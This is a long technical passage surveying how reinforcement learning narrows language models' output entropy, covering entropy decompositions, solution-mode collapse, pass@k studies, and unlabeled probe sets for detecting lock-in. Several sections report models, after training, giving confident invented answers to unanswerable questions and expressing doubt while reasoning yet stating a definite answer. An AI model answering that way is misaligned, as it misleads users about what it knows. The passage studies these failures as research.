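Within one model, stated confidence and token probabilities can also differ in how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After ordinary training on HotpotQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, while Damani and colleagues measured 0.72 for the average probability of the same model's answer tokens. In maths, neither measure did much better than chance.

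Low entropy in the confidence tokens is a problem only when the model states the same few values for easy and hard questions alike. A model that always states 0.3 for answers that are right 30% of the time has zero entropy there and perfect calibration. If it alternated between 0.1 and 0.5 instead, its expected squared error would rise by 0.04, the variance of its stated values. Fan and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

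Falling entropy and rising stated confidence share a mechanism, since training cannot reinforce a solution or an expression of doubt that the model no longer samples. But an entropy bonus that keeps solutions varied may not lower the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers. Repeating Jin and colleagues' four runs and recording stated confidence, ECE and AUROC in each would test whether changing policy entropy affects the confidence the model states in its answers.

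## Telling learning from lock-in when entropy falls

When entropy falls on a prompt, the model may have stopped making mistakes, stopped using one of its correct methods, or settled on one way of wording its answer. It may also have become more confident in a wrong answer. A single entropy value can't distinguish these cases, so Yu and colleagues split the entropy of the whole response into parts that help tell them apart.

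### Splitting whole-response entropy

Let $p$ be the probability that a checker accepts the model's response $Y$. Each response either passes or fails, so the entropy splits exactly:

$$H(Y) = h(p) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{failure}) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{success}),$$

where $h(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This outcome term measures uncertainty about success. It is largest when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The other terms measure variety among failures and among successes, weighted by how often each occurs.

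Correct solutions can differ in approach or only in wording. A solution mode is a group of correct solutions with the same core approach. If $Z$ is the mode of a solution, the variety among successes splits again:

$$H(Y \mid \text{success}) = H(Z \mid \text{success}) + \mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[H(Y \mid Z, \text{success})\bigr].$$

The first term covers different approaches, and the second covers different wordings of the same approach. Yu and colleagues also separate out responses that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, but the following example omits this category.

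Suppose a model can give 20 correct and 20 wrong responses to a prompt, all equally likely. The correct responses use two approaches, with ten wordings of each. The table shows what each part contributes to the total entropy, in nats, before training and after four possible changes.

| State of the model | Success | Outcome | Failures | Approaches | Wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
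| Before training | 50% | 0.69 | 1.50 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 3.69 |
| Improves, keeps all its variety | 90% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 2.07 | 3.32 |
| Improves, drops one approach | 90% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 | 2.07 | 2.70 |
| Improves, drops half the wordings | 90% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.45 | 2.70 |
| Gets worse, keeps all its variety | 10% | 0.33 | 2.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 3.32 |

When success rises to 90%, the outcome term falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats even if the correct solutions stay as varied as before. If the model then loses an approach, the total falls to 2.70 nats, but it falls to the same value if the model instead loses half the wordings, which does no harm. A model that succeeds only 10% of the time has the same total entropy as one that improved to 90%.

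Yu and colleagues define solution-mode collapse as a model's correct, valid solutions becoming concentrated on far fewer approaches. They measure it with the effective number of modes, $e^{H(Z \mid \text{success})}$. If a model's successful solutions are split equally between two approaches, the effective number is 2. If one approach grows to 95% of those solutions, the effective number falls to 1.22, or 61% of its original value.

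Average token entropy, which most training logs record, splits more simply:

$$\mathcal{H} = p\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{failure}},$$

where the average is taken within each response first. If successful responses average 0.2 nats per token and failed ones 0.4, raising success from 50% to 90% lowers the overall figure from 0.30 to 0.22 nats. Neither group of responses has become less varied.

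### Six objectives at two model sizes

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems with each of six objectives. These were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO, which adjusts advantages according to the model's uncertainty, and GTPO, which limits how much wrong rollouts can increase entropy. The table shows results on the MATH500 benchmark. Accuracy is for a single response generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, and "breadth kept" is the effective number of modes compared with the starting model.

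| Objective | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B breadth kept | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B breadth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 72.8% | – | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
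| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Entropy and accuracy had no stable link. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the two models still reached 61.0% and 71.0% accuracy, within 3 points of GRPO. However, GTPO had the lowest pass@64 and kept the least breadth at both sizes. A developer would have missed this damage by checking only accuracy, but might have stopped a run that was still learning if they had relied on entropy alone.

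The 7B run with Clip-Cov failed differently. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% 400 steps later and never recovered. (The results table gives 72.8% for the checkpoint at step 3,600, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every rollout failed, most groups had no difference in reward for the model to learn from. Tracking response length and the share of finished answers would have revealed this failure without an answer key.

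Every trained endpoint that Yu and colleagues could report had lost some breadth, from 0.1% to 16.3%. Models that kept more breadth also tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 over the six 3B models and 1.00 over the five larger ones. But four of the six trained 3B models had a slightly higher pass@64 than the starting model, so losing breadth did not always mean solving fewer problems.

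Failed responses had higher average token entropy than successful ones at all 12 endpoints. This was also true when Yu and colleagues compared failed and successful responses to the same questions, and the difference was statistically clear at 10 endpoints. So part of the usual fall in entropy probably comes from failures becoming rarer, as in the example with 0.2 and 0.4 nats.

Given the measured changes in all logits between checkpoints, the covariance formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a typical error of 13%. This strongly supports the formula, but it does not identify which uncertainty has disappeared, because the same change in entropy can come from fewer errors or fewer correct approaches.

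Yu and colleagues ran each setting with only one seed, used one model family, and relied on a model to judge whether the reasoning was valid. Small differences between objectives may therefore be noise, but GTPO's low pass@64 is more convincing because it appears at both model sizes.

### Measuring variety separately from accuracy

The number of different correct solutions in a batch of samples is an unreliable measure of collapse because it also rises with accuracy. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and spreads its correct solutions evenly over four approaches. Eight samples contain 1.35 correct approaches on average. After training, the model is always right, but it uses one approach 90% of the time, another 10%, and the other two never. The average rises to 1.57, even though the correct solutions have become less diverse.

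d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid this problem by measuring the chance that two correct responses use different modes:

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct responses in mode $c$. In the example, this value falls from 0.75 to 0.18. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) deals with the same problem by drawing exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each model before it compares their strategies.

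ModeBench, a benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, uses tasks such as graph colouring and Python coding, where a program can both check an answer and identify its mode, so no model has to judge whether two solutions differ. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms in five domains, using five seeds each. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In Python, the starting model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, while one trained model did so on only 22.

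Large commercial models can be even more concentrated. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got every answer right, but its eight answers to each problem contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. D'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier version of the model to compare it with, so this result does not show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration.

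Results with Re:Max, the same paper's training method, suggest that accuracy does not require this loss of diversity. Re:Max stores one checked example of each mode, or distinct approach, that the model finds and trains on all modes equally, so a rare approach gets as much practice as a common one. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it raised pass@8 by 90% compared with a close relative of GRPO and produced 1.9 times as many effective modes. It can preserve only approaches that the model has already found.

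### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

A model that stops using an approach may still be able to use it. The dispute over pass@k is about whether reinforcement learning removes abilities or only makes the model less likely to use them.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems on the first try, but the starting models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds of samples per problem. With 128 samples per problem, the starting version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva maths problems than the trained version. On AIME 2024, the starting model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this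 training makes known solutions easier to sample but does not create new ones.

They also tested whether low entropy explains the gap, by raising the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. A higher temperature makes every choice more random, so it is probably a poor way to restore a particular method that training has made rare.

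#### Lucky answers and hidden gains

One objection is that pass@k in maths can count lucky guesses as successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer as a success only when its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO beat its starting model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

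The size of such a gain can depend on the prompt. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a starting model whose prompt suppressed its usual long reasoning gave at least one right answer to 48% of 50 hard problems, but valid reasoning for only 16%. Training brought large gains under that prompt, but did not take the model beyond what the starting model could already solve with its normal reasoning mode on.

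Another objection is that an average can hide new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before, so pass@256 fell overall. A few of the apparent gains could be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

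Chen and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, but this experiment gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so training made the failed attempts less likely. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks, while updates on problems that the model usually solved lowered it.

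They argue that most ordinary updates are wasted if the goal is a high pass@256. If one rollout in eight is right, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can only concentrate the model's solutions. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the starting model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Updates on other problems can then remove the rare solution before training has reinforced it. Zhou treats falling entropy as a symptom, because the same sharpening helps on easy problems and hurts on rarely solved ones.

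#### How often new abilities appear

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning. Yang divided each accuracy gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight tries. After subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and 3.5% held up after further sampling or a reading of the solutions.

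A smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points to the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning corrected the model's usual answer on 29 school maths problems, but the model could already solve each of them within 64 samples before training.

One exception is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications of programs. With up to 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of 300 problems, while its fine-tuned starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing between 128 and 256 samples, but the starting model's pass@256 was below the trained model's pass@8.

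Solutions from a teacher can also extend the range of problems a model solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. When they began each of three rounds by fine-tuning each model on a few teacher-written solutions to problems near its limit, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that the missing solutions have to come from outside the model, because here the teacher supplied them.

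#### Solutions the model no longer starts

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested most directly whether a model can still use an approach it has abandoned. The study used Countdown puzzles, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program listed every correct solution and grouped them by opening, such as those beginning with "4 ×".

When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, single-try accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5% between steps 50 and 275, while pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The share of all correct solutions that appeared in 320 samples also fell, from 33.7% to 11.1%. The untrained model's pass@256 was only 22.8%, because it rarely followed the answer format. Whether training appears to broaden or narrow this model therefore depends on which checkpoint is the baseline.

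Zhou and Li then gave the model only the first number and operation of a correct solution. With this hint, it completed a solution 11.3% of the time at step 50 and 21.2% at step 275. Without the hint, it produced a solution with that opening 1.8% of the time at step 275. The test also covered 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275. Given those openings, it succeeded 47.5% of the time at step 50 and 52.9% at step 275, a difference within the margin of error, so it could still complete solutions that it had stopped starting on its own.

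The loss is still real for someone who can only sample from the model. The model had lost 33 problems since step 50 and solved none of them in 2,048 further samples. When Zhou and Li inserted a correct opening into its failed attempts at these problems, it completed a solution 17.6% of the time. An opening reveals much of the solution to a puzzle with three or four numbers, so this test may overstate how much skill remains on longer problems. But the pattern also appeared in ordinary maths. When the trained model was given first calculations that the starting model used and it did not, it reached a right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500.

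Narrowing was not inevitable either. In a series of OLMo-3 models, reinforcement learning after two other stages of post-training raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%. The entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 nats. In a Qwen2.5 model trained directly from its base version, that entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats, and pass@64 barely changed.

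Together, the studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which solutions a model tries. It sometimes adds new solutions, especially with outside guidance or when training concentrates on unsolved problems. It can also make old solutions so rare that they won't appear in any realistic number of samples, even though the model could still complete them.

### What remains measurable without answers

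The outcome term needs a verifier because it depends on the success rate. The division into failures and successes also needs one, as do solution modes, which Yu and colleagues define only among correct solutions. A developer therefore can't measure any of these parts on prompts without known answers.

A similar split is still possible if it uses the final answer $A$ in place of correctness, and groups all responses by approach $S$, whether they are right or wrong:

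$$H(Y) = H(A) + \mathbb{E}_A\bigl[H(S \mid A)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{A,S}\bigl[H(Y \mid A,S)\bigr].$$

The terms measure disagreement about the answer, variety of approaches to each answer, and variety of wording. In maths, a program can compare final answers. To compare approaches, *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a language model to group rollouts by high-level strategy, which does not require the correct answer.

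These terms can show how a model has narrowed, but not whether it has narrowed onto the correct answer. In the example with 40 responses, suppose the wrong responses all give the same answer and, like the correct ones, use two approaches with ten wordings each. Then a model that is right 90% of the time and a model that is wrong 90% of the time both have an answer entropy of 0.33 nats, an approach entropy of 0.69 nats and a wording entropy of 2.30 nats.

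A model's answers can also become less varied where it has learned nothing useful. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted different final answers during reinforcement learning and found fewer than in the starting model, even on questions that training had not solved. The loss of variety had spread to these from the solved questions. An answer key was needed to tell which questions were solved, but not to count the answers.

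## Building an unlabeled prompt set that can reveal lock-in

A developer can interpret falling entropy without an answer key by choosing prompts for which they know in advance whether entropy should fall. For example, a model should not answer "heads" to 95% of requests for a coin flip, however much it has learned. The table lists five kinds of prompt that could go into such a probe set.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What entropy should do | What a fall may mean |
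|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Flip a coin | Stay near a known value | Lock-in |
| Open-ended request | Write a metaphor about time | Stay well above zero | Fewer ideas, or a reasonable favourite |
| Unanswerable question | A word problem with a number missing | Fall only if the model learns to decline | Declining, or one invented answer |
| Question beyond the model's ability | A very hard maths problem | Stay high until the model can solve it | Lock-in, or unexpected learning |
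| Question the model should be learning | A new problem in the training subject | Fall | Usually learning |

Researchers have tested models on these kinds of prompts separately, mostly after training had finished. None of the studies below followed a combined set through a training run, so the combination is only a proposal. It is also unclear whether it would give a warning in time.

### Random choices with a known spread

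Random-choice prompts are the easiest to interpret because their target entropy is known exactly. It is 0.69 nats for a coin flip and 2.40 for an integer from 0 to 10. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama-3.1 models for such an integer until each had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models slightly favoured 7. Four versions with further training favoured it much more, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers.

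The same models played hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. A player who hides at random wins about 85% of the rounds. At 70 billion parameters, the base model won 75.5%, a version fine-tuned on example responses won 53.1%, and a version with preference training won 34.9%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered this to 33.2%. Most of the drop therefore came before reinforcement learning, so measuring the effect of that stage requires a comparison with the checkpoint just before it.

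Each random choice in a probe should come from a new conversation, because asking for several at once can hide lock-in. When West and Potts requested ten integers in one response, the 70-billion-parameter model trained with the full recipe came closer to an even spread than its base model, but it did so by avoiding repeats. Random lists of this length most often contain three repeats, while those from the further-trained models most often contained none.

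The prompt's wording and language matter too. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 spread its choices almost evenly over 21 integers in English but always gave the same integer in Chinese. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites earlier work in which open models' random numbers varied widely between prompts. A probe set with only one coin-flip prompt could therefore miss lock-in or exaggerate it.

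### Requests with many good answers

Open-ended requests have no exact target, but they are closer to what users ask for. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and 100 of their own, which ask for random choices, facts with many valid answers, creative writing and opinions. They sampled ten responses per prompt and counted the distinct ones, treating two responses as distinct if a user would benefit from seeing both. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct responses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76.

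A model with a low count may still be able to give other answers. When researchers let three models see their earlier responses and asked for a different one, the models' responses were roughly as varied as those of eight human writers.

Less variety isn't always a fault either. Zhang and colleagues point out that users may want a consistent answer to a question such as which car to buy. If a model settles on one car, it may have become better at judging cars. A request to name any African capital is a better probe because every correct answer is equally good.

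NoveltyBench compares released models with people, not with their own earlier checkpoints. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how lock-in changes across training stages. The researchers gave models 4,442 prompts of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly" and sampled 30 responses to each. They counted a prompt as biased if one answer appeared at least 20 times. In Olmo-3-7B, the share of biased prompts was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after fine-tuning on examples, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with checked answers. Lock-in grew at each stage after pretraining, and reinforcement learning added about 5 percentage points.

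The pretrained model received its prompts in a different format, which may explain part of the first increase. The team also sampled at a temperature of 0.6. At that temperature, a one-token choice between two answers that is 60/40 at temperature 1 becomes about 66/34, just enough to cross the cutoff. Even a 50/50 choice would cross it 10% of the time by chance.

Vo and colleagues then placed each request in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. One version of the model answered "Monarch" every time it was asked directly for a butterfly, and in 93% of the scenarios. When asked directly for a random number, it answered "42" 73% of the time, but it did so in only 13% of the scenarios. Across the four training stages, the share of prompts with a bias that survived rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. A probe set should therefore use several wordings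 of each request, to show whether the model has locked in an answer or only a response to one phrase.

The starting model can also be locked in already on some prompts. The pretrained Olmo-3 gave the same "random number" in all 30 samples, and fine-tuning made its answers to that prompt more varied. Entropy that starts at zero can't fall, so the developer should replace such prompts before training begins.

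### Questions that cannot be answered

Suppose a word problem omits a number needed to solve it. A model points this out in half of its responses, and the rest are spread evenly over five invented answers. The entropy over answers is 1.50 nats. It falls to zero if the model always points out the missing number, but also if it always gives the same invented answer. A developer can distinguish the two without an answer key by counting how often the model declines to answer.

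Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 such questions in *AbstentionBench*. Some have no known answer, a false premise or an answer that may have changed since training. Others depend on opinion, lack necessary context or leave the user's intention unclear. The team made some of the maths and science questions by deleting the background from ordinary problems, and kept the originals, which would expose a model that declines everything.

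In the Tülu 3 series of models, fine-tuning on examples and preference training mostly made the models better at declining to answer, but reinforcement learning with checked answers made them worse. On questions with missing context, however, performance had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning. Two reasoning models also declined 24% less often on average than the models they started from. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, learned by imitating a stronger model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

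*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable maths problems in one test before reinforcement learning and 8% afterwards. Other models showed similar drops.

These studies measured how often models declined to answer but did not measure their entropy. A probe should record both. It should also score the final answer separately from the reasoning, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't.

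Several things could still mislead a developer. A model may remember the original version of a well-known problem and fill in the missing number correctly. A system prompt can make a model decline more often, so the prompt has to stay the same at every checkpoint. Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response was a refusal to answer, and its judgments matched human labels only 88% of the time, so small changes in the results may be scoring errors.

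### Hard questions and questions the model should learn

If a model can't solve a problem, it has no good reason to settle on one answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* found that answers to unsolved problems can still become less varied, but a developer needs an answer key to know which problems those are.

In an experiment from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one competition problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training on that problem with a reward for the final answer raised the rate to 10.2%, while a reward that also credited intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. A developer who had labelled the problem "too hard" would have mistaken this improvement for lock-in. A fall on hard questions is therefore a reason to check some answers by hand, but it doesn't prove that something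 is wrong.

Questions the model should be learning to answer provide a comparison. If entropy falls on new maths problems but stays level on coin flips, the narrowing is at least limited to the subject the model is being trained on. If it falls by a similar amount on both, the model's outputs have probably narrowed in general.

However, a fall in entropy on these questions does not prove that the model is learning. Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3 on 100 maths prompts with random rewards. Entropy fell slightly on maths, code and instruction-following prompts, while accuracy on the maths test GSM8K dropped from 86% to about 32%. Scores on a general knowledge test and an instruction-following test fell by only 2 to 3 points. The entropy curves did not show that most of the damage was in maths.

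With 10,000 prompts from many subjects, random rewards instead made entropy rise sharply after about 400 steps, and all three benchmark scores collapsed. Entropy measured on a probe set should therefore trigger an alarm when it rises too high as well as when it falls too low.

### Entropy over tokens or meanings

Average token entropy can hide lock-in on a random choice. Suppose a model answers a coin-flip request with a ten-token sentence in which only the word "heads" or "tails" is uncertain. If the split moves from 50/50 to 95/5, average token entropy falls only from 0.069 to 0.020 nats. A small change in wording elsewhere in the sentence could offset that drop.

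Semantic entropy, which Cao and colleagues used to sort their training problems, avoids this by grouping responses that mean the same thing and measuring the spread over the groups. A probe can estimate each group's probability from its share of the samples. Yu and colleagues credit the approach to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). If a model always chooses the Monarch but words its answer in ten equally common ways, its whole-response entropy is 2.30 nats and its semantic entropy is zero.

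A program can group the answers to coin-flip prompts, but open-ended answers need a model to judge which ones match, and its mistakes affect the result. Zhang and colleagues report their classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text of their paper and 71% in the appendix. The same classifier should score every checkpoint, so that at least the method doesn't change during the run.

Text embeddings, which represent each response as a list of numbers, are a cheaper but less reliable alternative. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used them on 100 of the 26,000 open-ended queries in its Infinity-Chat dataset. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to a query had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas responses to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated queries are not a matched baseline.

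Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured a more suitable baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Similarity can also change without a change in ideas. Telling models to write as a poet nearly tripled the variety of the embeddings, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance.

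The effective number of ideas can also mislead. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, yet the effective number was 6.23 because many responses listed several metaphors. Among responses that gave only one, it was 1.86. A probe should therefore ask for one answer, and its report should include the share of the most common answer.

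### Fixed text or new responses

A developer can measure next-token entropy at every checkpoint, either on the same fixed text or on new responses written by that checkpoint. With fixed text, any change in entropy comes from the model's probabilities, not from differences in the sampled text. But as training continues, the model may become unlikely to write the fixed text, in which case its uncertainty there matters less.

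Measuring token probabilities on fixed text works well when a model answers immediately. For rock-paper-scissors, West and Potts added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could stand for each move, which gives the whole distribution without sampling error. This method works poorly for a model that reasons first. Once the reasoning has settled on "heads", that token has a probability near 1, even if half of the model's other responses end in "tails". Detecting that split requires sampling new responses. A reasonable design would use both methods, with a temperature of 1 and no top-p cutoff.

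### Keeping the probes out of training

Prompts from the training set are useful as a separate group, but they can't show whether narrowing has spread beyond them, because the reward acts on them directly. Prompts never used in reinforcement learning may still have appeared in an earlier training stage. Vo and colleagues based their prompts on Olmo's fine-tuning data, where they found a request for a random popular butterfly paired with the answer "monarch".

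Removing exact copies of the probe prompts from the training data may not be enough. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on varied answers to 60 of their 4,442 prompts. The share of biased prompts across the full set fell from 35.8% to 21.0%, while benchmark scores barely changed. This is useful if the goal is more varied answers, but a team that trains on requests for coin flips and random butterflies may no longer be able to use those kinds of prompt to detect lock-in elsewhere. The safest course is to keep the whole type of prompt out of training and not to use the probe scores to choose training settings.

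The developer should also finalize the prompts before looking at any results. Schaeffer and colleagues tested metaphors on 12 topics and found that those about time, the example Jiang and colleagues had featured, were among the least varied. A prompt set made up of such topics would exaggerate lock-in from the start.

### A published probe for computer-using agents

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that operate a desktop computer on a small probe set of 54 held-out situations from the early steps of 12 tasks. It sampled eight actions from each agent in each situation, grouped them by type and approximate screen position, and measured the entropy over the groups. The table converts the entropies from bits to nats. The pass@8 scores cover 300 tasks.

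| Agent | Action entropy | Effective number of actions | Pass@8 | Score on a refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.89 | 2.43 | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (ARPO) | 0.61 | 1.85 | 26.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts (ENVS) | 1.14 | 3.12 | 30.3% | 1.9% |
| ENVS, with interruptions during data collection | 1.20 | 3.31 | 29.0% | 16.7% |

Reinforcement learning lowered the agent's entropy, but the agent also completed more tasks. This drop is hard to interpret because nobody had established whether entropy should fall in the situations tested. Some situations may have only one sensible next action, in which case greater certainty is an improvement.

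The refusal scores are a good reason to use several kinds of probe. Ordinary ENVS training raised action entropy but nearly eliminated correct refusals, so a developer who measured only action entropy would have seen no problem with the agent.

The sample is also small. The paper describes five steps from each of 12 tasks, which would make 60 situations, but it reports 54 without explaining why. It also gives no error estimates. If entropy varies between situations with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and the two agents' values are independent, the standard error of the difference between their means is 0.10 nats with 54 independent situations. It rises to 0.20 nats if all situations from the same task behave alike, in which case the measured fall of 0.27 nats could be chance.

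### How many samples a coin flip needs

Published tests differ widely in how they divide their samples between prompts.

| Study | Prompts | Samples per prompt | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and Potts, random integers | 1 | 1,500 | Share of each integer |
| Vo and colleagues | 4,442 | 30 | Share of the most common answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,100 | 10 | Number of distinct answers |
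| Jiang and colleagues | 100 | 50 | Average similarity |
| ENVS probe | 54 | 8 | Entropy over actions |

Many prompts with a few samples each can reveal a general trend, but finding lock-in on a particular prompt takes more samples. If a model answers "heads" 95% of the time, eight samples will all be heads in 66% of tests, while a fair coin gives eight identical results in 0.8% of tests. A seven-to-one split is hard to interpret, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 7% of the time.

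With 100 samples the difference is much clearer. Suppose the split is 50/50 at the first checkpoint and 95/5 at a later one. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats. The standard error of the share of heads is 5 percentage points at first and 2.2 points later. For the later entropy, the standard error is approximately

$$\left|\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right| \times \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} = 2.94 \times 0.022 = 0.064 \text{ nats},$$

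which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 0.32 nats. A fair coin lands between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time, which corresponds to an entropy of at least 0.67. The two results are therefore easy to tell apart.

A developer could raise an alarm when either side reaches 70 of the 100 samples, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.61 nats or less. A fair coin would do this about once in 13,000 tests, so a run with 100 such prompts and 50 checkpoints should produce 0.4 false alarms on average. The threshold would catch a 95/5 split almost always, an 80/20 split about 99% of the time, and a 70/30 split only about half the time. These figures follow from the binomial distribution. No study has tested the threshold on a model during training.

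Many models won't start at 50/50, so it is usually better to compare later checkpoints with the model's first one. If the split moves from 70/30 to 80/20, the standard error of the change is about 6 points with 100 samples at each checkpoint, so the 10-point shift could easily be noise. With 400 samples at each checkpoint, the standard error is about 3 points, and the shift is unlikely to be chance.

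Prompts with more possible answers need more samples, because small samples underestimate entropy. With $K$ equally likely answers and $n$ samples, the average shortfall is about $(K-1)/(2n)$ nats. If a prompt asks for an integer from 0 to 10 and every integer is equally likely, the true entropy is 2.40 nats, but 30 samples would give about 2.23 on average. A developer who took 30 samples at one checkpoint and 300 at the next would see the estimated entropy rise by about 0.15 nats even if the model had not changed.

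## How reliably unlabeled entropy and confidence signals give warning

With enough samples, a developer can measure a fall in entropy on a probe set quite precisely. But the fall is useful as a warning only if it comes before the damage and is rare in healthy runs. Researchers have tested the timing in a few settings, with mixed results, but they have hardly tested how often entropy falls in healthy runs.

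### Does entropy fall first?

Zhang (2026) ran the most direct test of timing in *Silent Collapse*, where each generation of a small language model trained on text from the previous one. The alarm triggered when next-token entropy on a fixed set of texts fell below half its starting value. The model counted as collapsed once its perplexity on held-out text rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed above that threshold. Over five runs, the median alarm came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6.

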